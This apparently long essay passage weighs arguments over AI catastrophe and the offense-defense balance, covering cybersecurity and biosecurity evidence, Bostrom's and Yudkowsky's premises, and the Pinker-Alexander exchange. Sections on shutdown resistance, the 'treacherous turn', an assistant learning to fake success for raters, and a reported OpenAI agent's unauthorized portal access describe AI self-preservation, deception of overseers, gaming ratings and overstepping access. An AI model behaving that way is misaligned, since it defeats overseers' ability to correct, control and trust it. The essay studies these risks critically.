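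With ten flaws in total and equal effort on both sides, the results are as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders put little effort into searching for flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more searching by both helps the attacker. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, more searching helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in land invasions. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because the enemy can walk around it, so extending it along the whole border much more than doubles its value.

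When both sides invest more in missiles and interceptors, the attacker keeps gaining. If each interceptor destroys its target 80 per cent of the time, two of 10 missiles get past 10 interceptors on average, and 20 of 100 get past 100. The defender cannot fill the sky with interceptors. Much therefore depends on whether the defender can cover every possible route of attack. Software has a finite number of flaws, although new code adds more. The number of possible viruses is practically unlimited, so nobody can prepare a vaccine for each. But every airborne virus has to travel through air, which people can filter without knowing what is in it.

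Some optimists argue that the balance between attack and defense rarely shifts much. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, relies partly on long-run death rates from conflict, which show no clear trend despite centuries of new weapons. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024) that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. Nuclear weapons show why he is right. No country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, yet these weapons have killed nobody in war since 1945 because governments fear retaliation, which would not deter a cult that wants everyone to die.

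*A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* likens the fear that the balance between attack and defense will be badly upset to old predictions that the world would run out of oil. This is a version of Julian Simon's argument about scarce metals, except that attacks, rather than high prices, prompt people to look for solutions. The argument is plausible for burglary or computer crime, where many small losses lead people to improve their defenses, but it works much less well when the first loss is enormous.

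A shift towards attack does not always make things worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace with little military spending. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must pay for large forces to deter each other and any war they fight is long and costly. When attack has a very large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be shorter and smaller. This last result depends on wars leaving something to fight over, so it gives little reassurance about engineered pandemics.

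### Building the defences first

If the order of inventions matters, people may be able to improve it. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies, particularly those that raise existential risk, and speed up those that protect people from nature or from other technologies. This can help even if someone will eventually invent everything possible, because a vaccine that arrives a year before a disease does far more good than one that arrives a year after. Bostrom would speed up work on disease outbreak monitoring and better air filters, for example, but would rather nobody looked for cheaper ways to enrich uranium. He warns that the principle offers no lasting protection if destruction still has the advantage when technology is fully mature.

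Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, built a version of techno-optimism around this idea. He set it out in *My techno-optimism* (2023), after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto that celebrated technology with few reservations. Buterin calls his approach d/acc, for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he calls for speeding up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. He applies this to physical security, biology, computing and public information.

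Buterin rejects giving up freedom for safety, arguing that central authorities are often a source of danger themselves. For example, government-funded research may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic, though its origin remains disputed, and the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus spread through the air. He also favours defence because, when attack is easy, people look for a strong protector, who may then stay in charge permanently.

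He imagines a successful defence against a new virus in 2042. Monitoring of sewage and social media has stopped two earlier outbreaks. This time, most buildings filter their air, cheap testers detect the virus in a breath, and 60 per cent of people wear masks or stay at home when the testers indicate that they should. The outbreak dies out in two months. Imperfect defences could achieve this in combination. In a hypothetical case where each infected person would normally infect three others, if filters prevent 40 per cent of infections and masks and isolation prevent half of the rest, each person infects only 0.9 others. The outbreak then shrinks, although neither measure would have stopped it alone.

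The idea has also attracted funding. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, reported that the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First had launched a programme for companies working on defensive technology.

Buterin agreed with critics that if superintelligence is only a few years away, there may be no time to build all these defences, and people will also have to slow down the dangerous work. He proposed legal liability and, if that proved too weak, hardware that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. This brings him closer to Bostrom, who always meant the principle to include slowing some things down.

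It is also hard to tell defensive technologies from offensive ones. An air filter is almost purely protective, but a program that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs it. This is why the recent evidence from cybersecurity is so informative.

### What has happened in software?

Researchers recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

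Because the total number of known flaws has more than doubled, this steady share implies that the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, from about 700 to 1,400. But defenders now know about tens of thousands of flaws they would otherwise have missed, and attackers have exploited almost none of them. Attackers may still exploit some of the flaws found late in the year.

Large companies can fix flaws at the new pace. According to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, by Krebs on Security, Microsoft fixed more flaws in October 2026 than in any earlier full year. Smaller projects, many run by volunteers, are struggling to keep up. In April 2026, in an example of differential technological development, Anthropic held back a model called Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected organizations so that they could secure their software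 before others had similar tools. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the software flaws its AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, published by Infosecurity Magazine in November 2026, cites VulnCheck's count of 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. The ledger therefore showed fixes for only about 4 per cent of these flaws. Many of the reports may have been recent, and some fixes may not yet have appeared in the ledger.

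In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, more searching eventually favors the defender, but this assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. If repairs are slow and defenders fix only 4 per cent, the attacker can still use an average of 9.6 of the ten flaws in the example even when both sides have found them all, so more searching never favors the defender. Software defence is now limited by the work of writing, testing and installing repairs, and AI will help defenders most if it speeds up that work too. Garfinkel and Dafoe also mention that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would favor defence because a defender who uses them would know more of what an attacker knows.

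Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, and reported two critical flaws to its developers. The developers released repairs on 21 October 2026, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, but news of the flaws leaked early. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites because they feared that attackers with AI would act before everyone had installed the repairs. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

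Kurzweil could fairly count this as a success. Defenders found the flaws, repaired them quickly and avoided disaster. But they had the advantage that the people who found the flaws first chose to report them, and they cannot rely on that.

Some critics think that fear of superintelligence distracts people from ordinary security work. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) discusses an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorized access to a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI told the government 84 days later, in an email to a public inbox. The government found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's health records. Korman argues that this was an ordinary security failure, and that people who believe no control could ever hold a superintelligence have little reason to improve the controls that exist. Better controls would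 help against today's systems, but they might not hold a much more capable one.

### What has happened in biology?

Biology is the field where Joy's fear of knowledge-enabled destruction is most plausible, so researchers have tested whether AI gives dangerous help to people without training. In early 2024, Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI gave 50 experts and 50 students written tasks related to biological threats. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

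Later models helped more with written work. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported a trial with groups of about eight to ten people. Those who used the model without its safeguards averaged 63 per cent on their written plans, and those with only the internet averaged 25 per cent. In early 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with access to AI answered its questions about four times as accurately as those without.

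Practical laboratory work has proved harder. In the summer of 2025, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks using either AI systems and the internet or the internet alone. About 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group completed the core sequence of tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

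This trial is the best evidence that reading good advice is different from being able to follow it. The result fits well with Hanson's scepticism. Yet only four or five people in each group completed the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a lot since then. The results are weak evidence about people who already have some training, for whom the same help might matter more.

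Biological defence has become faster too. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. The first volunteer received an experimental vaccine on 16 March, and Britain began vaccinating the public on 8 December. Earlier vaccines had usually taken many years to develop. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the COVID-19 vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year of use. But by the time Britain began vaccinating, the official worldwide death toll had passed 1.5 million, and many people in poor countries waited more than another year for a dose.

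Governments and vaccine developers have since adopted the goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even that might be too slow without other measures. If infections kept doubling every three days, one case would become more than eight billion in 99 days. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or avoid one another, but a fast vaccine still needs to be combined with early detection and with measures such as filtered air, which work before anyone has identified the virus.

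Detection has had some successes. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before it had paralysed anyone, and health authorities offered an extra vaccine dose to nearly a million children. The scientists knew what to look for, and a vaccine already existed. An unfamiliar virus would be harder to recognize, and monitoring that could detect one covers only a small part of the world.

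These defences also have to survive changes of government. In August 2025 the American health department wound down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

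## Would a superintelligent AI be a danger to everyone?

Most of the dangers in software and biology come from people who misuse a tool. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares worry more about a machine that could kill everyone even though nobody wanted it to. Their argument has five premises:

1. People can build a superintelligence.
2. Intelligence does not determine goals, so a very intelligent system could pursue almost anything. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
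3. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis, because very different goals lead to the same instruments, or means.
4. Training does not reliably give an AI the goals its makers intended.
5. The first serious failure could be the last, because a superintelligence could stop people from correcting it.

Bostrom concluded that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of creating a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe would be almost certain if anyone built one with present methods, so they need stronger versions of most of the premises.

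| Subject of the premise | Enough for Bostrom's conclusion | What near-certainty requires |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | It is possible | It is possible (the warning applies only if someone builds it) |
| Goals | High intelligence can go with inhuman goals | Intelligence gives almost no push towards humane goals |
| Resources and shutdown | Many goals favour taking control | Nearly every goal that training might produce does |
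| Training | It may instil the wrong goals | Present methods practically always do |
| Second chances | A failure might be irreversible | No earlier failure leads people to fix the problem in time |

A "goal" here is whatever outcome a system's choices steer towards, whether or not it feels anything. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Tim Gowers (2026) recalls arguing to Yudkowsky in January 2025 that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. The usual reply is that a chess program can beat its opponent even though it wants to win only in the sense that it keeps finding moves that lead to winning. Gowers now says he was offering little more than "level-1 arguments", the ones that come to mind first and have well-known answers. He remains very uncertain about the risk, and he advises people who dismiss it to find responses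 to those answers.

### Is superintelligence a coherent idea?

Pinker's main objection concerns the meaning of "intelligence". In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the first of his two exchanges with Aaronson in 2022, he defined it as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball tactic is clever if a team wants to win and stupid if it wants to lose, and it may work under professional rules but fail under college ones. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. On this view, engineers will go on making "better and better gadgets", but there is no reason to expect the best driving system to be a good babysitter.

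Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence and offered an example instead. Suppose a computer simulated Albert Einstein's brain at a thousand times its original speed. Given the physics of 1904, the simulation would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later, and in a year it would do a thousand years of thinking. Aaronson then imagined similar simulations of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker, each able to work with thousands of copies of itself. He did not expect developers to build AI by copying brains. He used the example to argue that if the brain is a physical system that a computer can imitate, the only obstacles to building something most people would call superintelligent are engineering problems.

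Pinker answered that Einstein was not brilliant at everything. In the early 1950s Einstein thought that only a world government could prevent humanity's destruction, and a faster Einstein would have reached the same opinion sooner. Pinker also argued that speed does little for a search that grows exponentially. If every extra bit of complexity doubles the number of possible theories, a machine that searches a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more bits. Aaronson replied that this changes the example, because the simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for ignoring hopeless theories, and the speed would add to it.

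Pinker's point about experiments is harder to answer. Thinking faster does not make laboratories, telescopes or clinical trials produce data faster. If a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of experiments, thinking a thousand times faster cuts the nine years to about three days, but the project still takes just over a year. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but testing it took most of 2020.

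This should make people doubt predictions that a superintelligence would cure every disease within weeks, but it is less reassuring about the danger. Mathematics and programming need few physical experiments, and AI has advanced especially fast in both. Much of the delay with vaccines also came from making sure they were safe, which a system indifferent to human life could skip. And a machine does not have to do science a thousand times faster than people to defeat them, since a smaller lead in planning, persuasion and hacking might be enough.

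In the second exchange, Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's superpowers. We can imagine a being that flies, sees through walls and lifts cars, and engineers have built separate machines that do each of these things. Pinker argued that this does not imply a single "superpower" that engineers could produce by improving steroids. Aaronson noticed that this was a different objection, which treated superintelligence as a coherent idea that is impossible in practice, like a perpetual motion machine. The laws of physics forbid perpetual motion, so Pinker now had to explain what forbids superintelligence. Aaronson saw no reason to think the human brain was anywhere near the physical limit, since it had to fit through the birth canal, move around and run on very little energy, and evolution did not shape it for advanced mathematics.

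Pinker replied that people also foresaw nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which are possible but nobody has built because they would be very hard to make and not much use. He asked what economic reason anyone would have to duplicate a whole human being when it is hard enough to build a tool that does one thing well. Aaronson answered that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have said the same about a single device for playing music, keeping a calendar and talking to friends. Pinker's economic argument looks weak in 2026, when several of the world's richest companies are competing to sell general-purpose models. He is probably right that no machine will be all-knowing or equally good at everything, but the argument for catastrophe can still hold, because it depends only on machines surpassing people at the kinds of work that bring power.

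### Would a more intelligent system have better goals?

Bostrom's standard illustration of the orthogonality thesis is a superintelligence that cares only about making paperclips. It would understand people well but use them as raw material, because its goal gave them no value. He chose a silly goal to show that becoming more skilled at reaching a goal does not make the goal more sensible.

Pinker, like Bostrom, accepts that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals. He told Aaronson that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent and that someone has to build it into a system. He infers that intelligence alone gives machines no reason to become tyrants, while Bostrom infers that it gives them no reason to be kind. Both inferences are sound, but neither establishes which goals AI systems will actually acquire, and the danger depends on those goals.

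Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, rejects the practical form of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. He accepts at most what he jokingly calls a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", that the two are only loosely connected. He thinks education has widened people's sympathies and helped end slavery, improving what they want as well as their ability to get it. A paperclip maximizer would have to master moral philosophy to deceive people, yet never use it to question its own purpose. Aaronson considers this possible, but he thinks someone would normally have to work to separate intelligence and goals that far. He also sees the Second World War as a rough, civilization-scale test of the connection, in which the more moral side won partly because it attracted better scientists.

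All this evidence comes from human beings, who are born with some capacity for sympathy that education can extend. Even among people the link is unreliable. Aaronson himself says the world would have been better off if A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad, had never learned to build a bomb. A machine might likewise know what people consider right without acting on it. Aaronson's view is more plausible for systems that learn from enormous amounts of human writing than for the hand-programmed paperclip machine. He points out that ChatGPT's goal could be described as being helpful, predicting the next word, both or neither, and that future systems may also have partial or changeable goals.

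The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. That is enough reason not to assume that a superintelligence would be benevolent, but Yudkowsky's near-certainty of catastrophe requires evidence about which combinations are likely.

### Why would a machine resist shutdown?

In a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described a robot built only to play good chess. If it could reason about its situation, it would realize that it can't win games while switched off and that it would play better with more computers. Unless its designers took precautions, it would therefore try to stop anyone from switching it off and might break into other machines to copy itself. Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, makes the same point with a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched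 off. Bostrom's list of means that serve almost any goal also includes protecting the goal from change, becoming more intelligent and developing better technology.

A small calculation shows why most goals might give an AI system a reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose a system can either shut down or carry on and later choose among three other outcomes. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, shutdown ranks first a quarter of the time. If carrying on leads to 99 other outcomes, shutdown ranks first 1 per cent of the time. Alex Turner and colleagues proved a more general version of this result in 2021. But it applies to ideal decision-makers with randomly chosen goals, which developers don't build. Turner has since warned against using the result to predict how trained AI systems will behave.

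Pinker thinks that people who fear a takeover are projecting human psychology onto machines. Natural selection made people, and men in particular, compete for status and power. An engineered tool has no such history, and he told Aaronson that it was a mistake to imagine one developing an "alpha-male lust for domination". In *Enlightenment Now* he also wrote that intelligence and a drive for conquest do not always go together even in people, citing women as his example.

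This misses Omohundro's argument, though it is a good answer to many films. The chess robot's only goal is chess. It seeks computers as a means to that goal, just as a person with no love of money still needs some to go on holiday. Pinker and Russell discussed this on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2020, where Pinker again complained that people were attributing a will to power to software. Russell invited him to publish his reasons for not worrying, so that others could look for flaws in them.

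Pinker could make the better objection that the argument applies mainly to open-ended goals. A robot that has delivered the coffee has nothing left to gain from more computers, and few office managers would want one that fought to protect itself while fetching it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, commenting on Aaronson's essay, sees no reason to expect a superintelligence to pursue any single goal obsessively, since people can't fully explain even present systems as pursuing one. But many of the jobs that companies would most like to give to AI, such as running a business or winning a war, are open-ended and competitive.

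Russell thinks designers can remove much of the danger by making a machine uncertain about what people want. He and three colleagues, led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, worked out the mathematics in the paper *The Off-Switch Game*. Suppose a robot has a plan with a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth minus 10. On average, acting immediately is worth 2 points and switching itself off is worth nothing. If the robot proposes the plan and lets the owner veto it, the owner will approve it only when it is good, which is worth 6 points on average. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, unless it is already sure of its goal and so gains nothing from the veto.

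The result depends on the owner judging plans well and the robot being uncertain about the right things. Ryan Carey later showed that a robot with mistaken assumptions may still resist shutdown, and nobody has a reliable way to train a large language model to have this kind of uncertainty. Still, Russell's work shows that an intelligent machine can let people switch it off, which counts against the view that catastrophe is inevitable.

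### Why not give it the right goals?

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker mocks the idea of a machine clever enough to rewire human brains but too stupid to understand what its owners meant. Someone who asks an AI to cure cancer obviously doesn't want it to experiment on unwilling patients or kill everyone who might get the disease. He also notes that engineers design products to meet many conditions at once and would hardly give one only a single instruction.

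Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a machine may understand exactly what its programmers meant and still do something else, because it pursues the goal they actually gave it. People are in a similar position with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, partly by making sex pleasant. Biologists understand this well, but they use contraception like everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on this comparison because modern developers don't write down a system's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system's answers score well, much as evolution adjusted genes, and don't know in detail what those numbers make the system pursue.

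Suppose a company trains an AI assistant on ratings from its customers. The assistant could learn to solve customers' problems or to convince customers that it has. Both would earn high ratings as long as customers can easily check the result, so the company could not tell from the ratings which the assistant had learned. The difference would appear only when the assistant started doing work that customers could not check. Developers can try to catch this earlier by looking inside the system or by testing it in unusual situations, but experiments are needed to find out how well these methods work.

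Evolution is an imperfect guide to what training will do because it has no foresight, whereas developers can notice a bad tendency and change the training. Selection by people has sometimes worked very well. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, choosing the tamest in each generation, and within a few decades most of the animals were eager for human company. A defender of Yudkowsky would answer that the foxes never became intelligent enough to understand the breeders' test and fake the result. That made the breeders' job easier, but it doesn't show that AI developers will always fail at theirs.

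Barak also argues, against the paperclip story, that reducing the risk would be less of a problem if AI systems really did stick to whatever objective their makers gave them. The older worry was that a machine would follow a badly worded instruction too faithfully, but the worry about trained systems is that they may not adopt the instruction as their goal at all. This makes their behaviour harder to predict, but it also makes it harder to be confident that they will all turn against people. The evolutionary comparison cannot justify raising the estimated chance of failure from substantial to nearly 100 per cent.

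### Would people get a second chance?

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker also finds it hard to believe that people brilliant enough to create an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. He argues that AI will develop gradually, like other technologies, with engineers continually testing it and improving its safety.

Brilliant people do release things they have not tested well enough. Boeing had excellent engineers, and regulators approved its 737 MAX, yet a control system that relied on a single sensor helped cause two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Airlines kept flying the plane after the first crash and stopped only after the second. Boeing then corrected the fault. Aviation has become very safe by learning from accidents in this way, but this requires that people are left to correct the mistakes.

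Testing also becomes less informative when failures are rare. If a system behaves well in 10,000 tests, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about three times in 10,000. A system that people use a million times a day could still fail 300 times a day. Even this calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way after testing as during it. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with the wrong goals cooperates while it is weak, because misbehaving would lead its makers to change it, and stops cooperating once they no longer can. A safe system and a dangerous one would then both behave well in tests. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem with launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach when something unexpected happens in space.

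Barak doubts that an AI could keep up such a deception. Modern systems do nothing perfectly, and they still made embarrassing mistakes in recognizing images a decade after their breakthrough at that task. If thousands of copies of a model were hiding their intentions, some should slip up before any was powerful enough to take over. This seems the most serious objection to the claim that disaster is nearly certain, because developers would very probably get some warning from weaker systems.

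A warning helps only if people understand it and act on it, though. Developers might train a model until it stopped showing the suspicious behaviour, without knowing whether they had changed its goals or taught it to hide them better. They might also be racing competitors who saw no such warning. Bostrom's conclusion needs only a reasonable chance that warnings would fail in these ways, while Yudkowsky has to assume that they would fail practically every time.

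### How much can a chain of premises prove?

According to Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker also accused his opponents of starting with a couple of assumptions and then adding "one dubious assumption after another", without drawing on biology, psychology, the history of technology or knowledge of real AI. He is right that an argument becomes less likely to hold with each uncertain premise it needs. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each of the five premises the same probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

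| Confidence in each premise | Confidence in all five |
|---|---|
| 99% | 95% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 20% | 0.03% |

Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each premise is still far from certain of the conclusion. But someone who thinks each premise only slightly more likely than not still faces a risk that nobody would accept from an aeroplane. To make the danger negligible, a sceptic therefore has to find at least one premise that is very probably false.

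Soares objected in 2022 to treating ruin as a single chain of conditions that must all hold. He argued that survival also requires many things to go right, including technical success, caution by every leading developer and competent governments, so ruin can come about in many ways. He has a point, but these conditions are not independent. A reliable method of alignment, for instance, would make each company's caution matter much less.

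The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman gave up mathematical research for AI safety in 2026, just after winning a Fields Medal. Explaining Tsimerman's reasons, Gowers calculates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent would save over eight million lives on average. The calculation doesn't depend on extinction being likely, only on the work having some effect, which is difficult to know in advance.

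### The exchange of autumn 2026

Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on 20 September 2026, complaining that Pinker had spent enough time calling people like him "paranoid and preposterous". Pinker declined in an open letter six days later. He argued that formal debates reduce a complicated issue to two sides and reward clever insults. He thought bets were useful if they were on predictions people could check, rather than on who would persuade an audience. He denied calling Alexander names, praised his integrity and said they agreed on almost everything. His first example of a preposterous doom scenario was the paperclip maximizer, an AI that consumes human bodies to make paperclips.

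Pinker's letter also gave four arguments against superintelligence, starting with his familiar objection to treating intelligence as a quantity. Alexander replied on 6 October. He agreed that debates are a bad way to find the truth, but said he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable. He also said he needed no theory of intelligence to make his case. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will surpass humans. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but knows of no good reason for it to do so just before that point.

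Alexander also drew on psychology, Pinker's own field, to argue against him. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern they summarize in a number called *g*. Pinker defends *g* as a measure of differences between people but had told Aaronson in 2022 that it was irrelevant to AI. He likened it to a consumer magazine's overall score for cars. A car with a powerful engine often has a good sound system too, but nobody can use the score to explain how either works or to design a "supervehicle". Alexander answered that researchers have found similar patterns in rats, other primates and birds. He added that the AI systems that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in these skills.

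Both men can be right. The newer models have had more computing power and more data, which could improve many separate mechanisms at once, just as a bigger budget lets a manufacturer improve every part of a car. The correlation therefore doesn't prove that intelligence is one thing, but it does suggest that developers can improve many abilities together by spending more. For safety, that matters more than how many mechanisms produce those abilities. So far, Alexander has also been better at predicting what larger models could do.

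Pinker returned to the subject on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI waits until alignment appears to be solved, helps to cure most diseases and end poverty, and then exterminates humanity with biological weapons because people have become an obstacle. Pinker stresses that Alexander considers extinction by AI a real possibility and not just a thought experiment. The essay then discusses intelligence, consciousness, altruism and rationality.

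The scenario vividly illustrates instrumental convergence combined with a treacherous turn, but its details make it easy to criticize. Any story that specific is unlikely to come true exactly as written, and showing that it is far-fetched does little to rule out other ways AI could kill everyone. Gowers mentions a paper in which Tsimerman and Andrew Critch try to classify those ways. Such a classification is a better basis for an argument than a single story.

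Part of the dispute is about who would control the physical world. In Robbins's satirical account, Pinker is reassured that AI depends on chips and electricity that people produce, while Alexander expects people to hand over control themselves. Pinker's safeguard is real in 2026, since a machine that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity. It would weaken as companies used robots and AI to run factories and power stations, which they have good commercial reasons to do. How long it lasts therefore depends largely on human choices, so either Pinker or Alexander could be right.

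Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their tone suggests, as both think governments should regulate AI without banning it. By Robbins's account, Pinker's proposals include legal liability for harm, and Alexander would limit computing power. Alexander also thinks that if alignment research fails, people will need a permanent ban on minds smarter than their own. Pinker had told Aaronson that the real hazards of AI, such as unemployment, unfair discrimination and fraud, would each need their own mix of policies and fixes, as falls, fires and drownings do. He and Alexander therefore disagree mainly about whether AI will always leave people time to make those fixes. On 27 November Pinker took his case to Michael Shermer's podcast, where the questions included whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power (Shermer, 2026, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*).

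### Would merging with machines solve the problem?

Kurzweil doesn't share Pinker's doubts about superintelligence, so he answers Bostrom and Yudkowsky by predicting that people will merge with it. There would then be no separate machine to turn against them, and the merged intelligence would have human goals because some of its thinking would be human.

Kurzweil's plan to merge humans with AI has something in common with proposals from the other side. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses "augmentation", which means starting with a mind that already has decent motives and making it more intelligent, so that good motives don't have to be created from nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar reason for hoping that genetically enhanced researchers will one day solve alignment. If merging came first, it might well be safer than training a superintelligence from scratch.

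On Kurzweil's own timetable, people merge with AI only after it has been built, so they would first have to live for several years with an AI that is not part of them. The technology for merging is also at an early stage. In 2024 the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, a paralysed man, learned to move a computer cursor by thought. This helped him greatly, but it is very far from an extra layer of neocortex. Bostrom doubted in 2014 that such implants would help healthy people much, because the eyes already deliver information faster than the brain can use it. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister have since estimated that human thought and action run at only about ten bits per second.

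A brain so much slower than its artificial partner might not stay in charge. If people multiply their intelligence as much as Kurzweil predicts, the original brain will contribute less than a millionth of the total. He could reply that small parts often steer large ones. The human neocortex is much bigger than the regions that produce hunger and fear, yet much of its activity serves them. But evolution took millions of years to arrange this. To make an artificial cortex serve a human brain in the same way, engineers would have to solve the alignment problem by ensuring that it reliably pursued the brain's goals.

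A company or an army whose AI had to wait for human thoughts would be slower than a rival whose AI did not, so competition would tempt it to leave the humans out. Human motives would not guarantee safety either, since a dictator with a vastly enlarged mind would still have a dictator's motives. And people who refused a brain implant, or could not afford one, would live alongside minds far more powerful than their own, with no more control over them than over a separate AI.

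## What has the behaviour of AI systems shown so far?

Researchers cannot test a superintelligence until one exists, but they can test how capable current AI systems are and whether those systems do what people intend. These questions need separate answers because a system can become more capable without becoming more trustworthy.

### How well have claims about AI's limits held up?

In his October letter to Pinker, Alexander collects Pinker's remarks from 2019, 2022 and 2023, which he reads as doubting that AI would get much better. The first dates from around the release of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. By 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then another. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they would not. A year later,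 GPT-4 solved problems like this easily.

In 2023 Pinker told the *Harvard Gazette* that ChatGPT could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

Alexander says Pinker seemed to find any further improvement implausible, which is harsher than this quotation supports. Pinker doubted that improvement would be exponential, which is a doubt about its speed. His main complaint in 2022 was that general intelligence is an incoherent target. But he and Marcus also used particular models' mistakes to judge what the whole approach could achieve, and those mistakes turned out to be poor evidence.

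### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve for its chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person t hours:

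p = 1/(1 + (t/h)<sup>k</sup>)

Here h is the system's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and k determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 10 hours and k is 1, the system succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks that take a person 2.5 hours and on 20 per cent of those that take 40 hours.

A 10-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 10 hours, not to how long a system can work alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Success rates also vary between tasks near the horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

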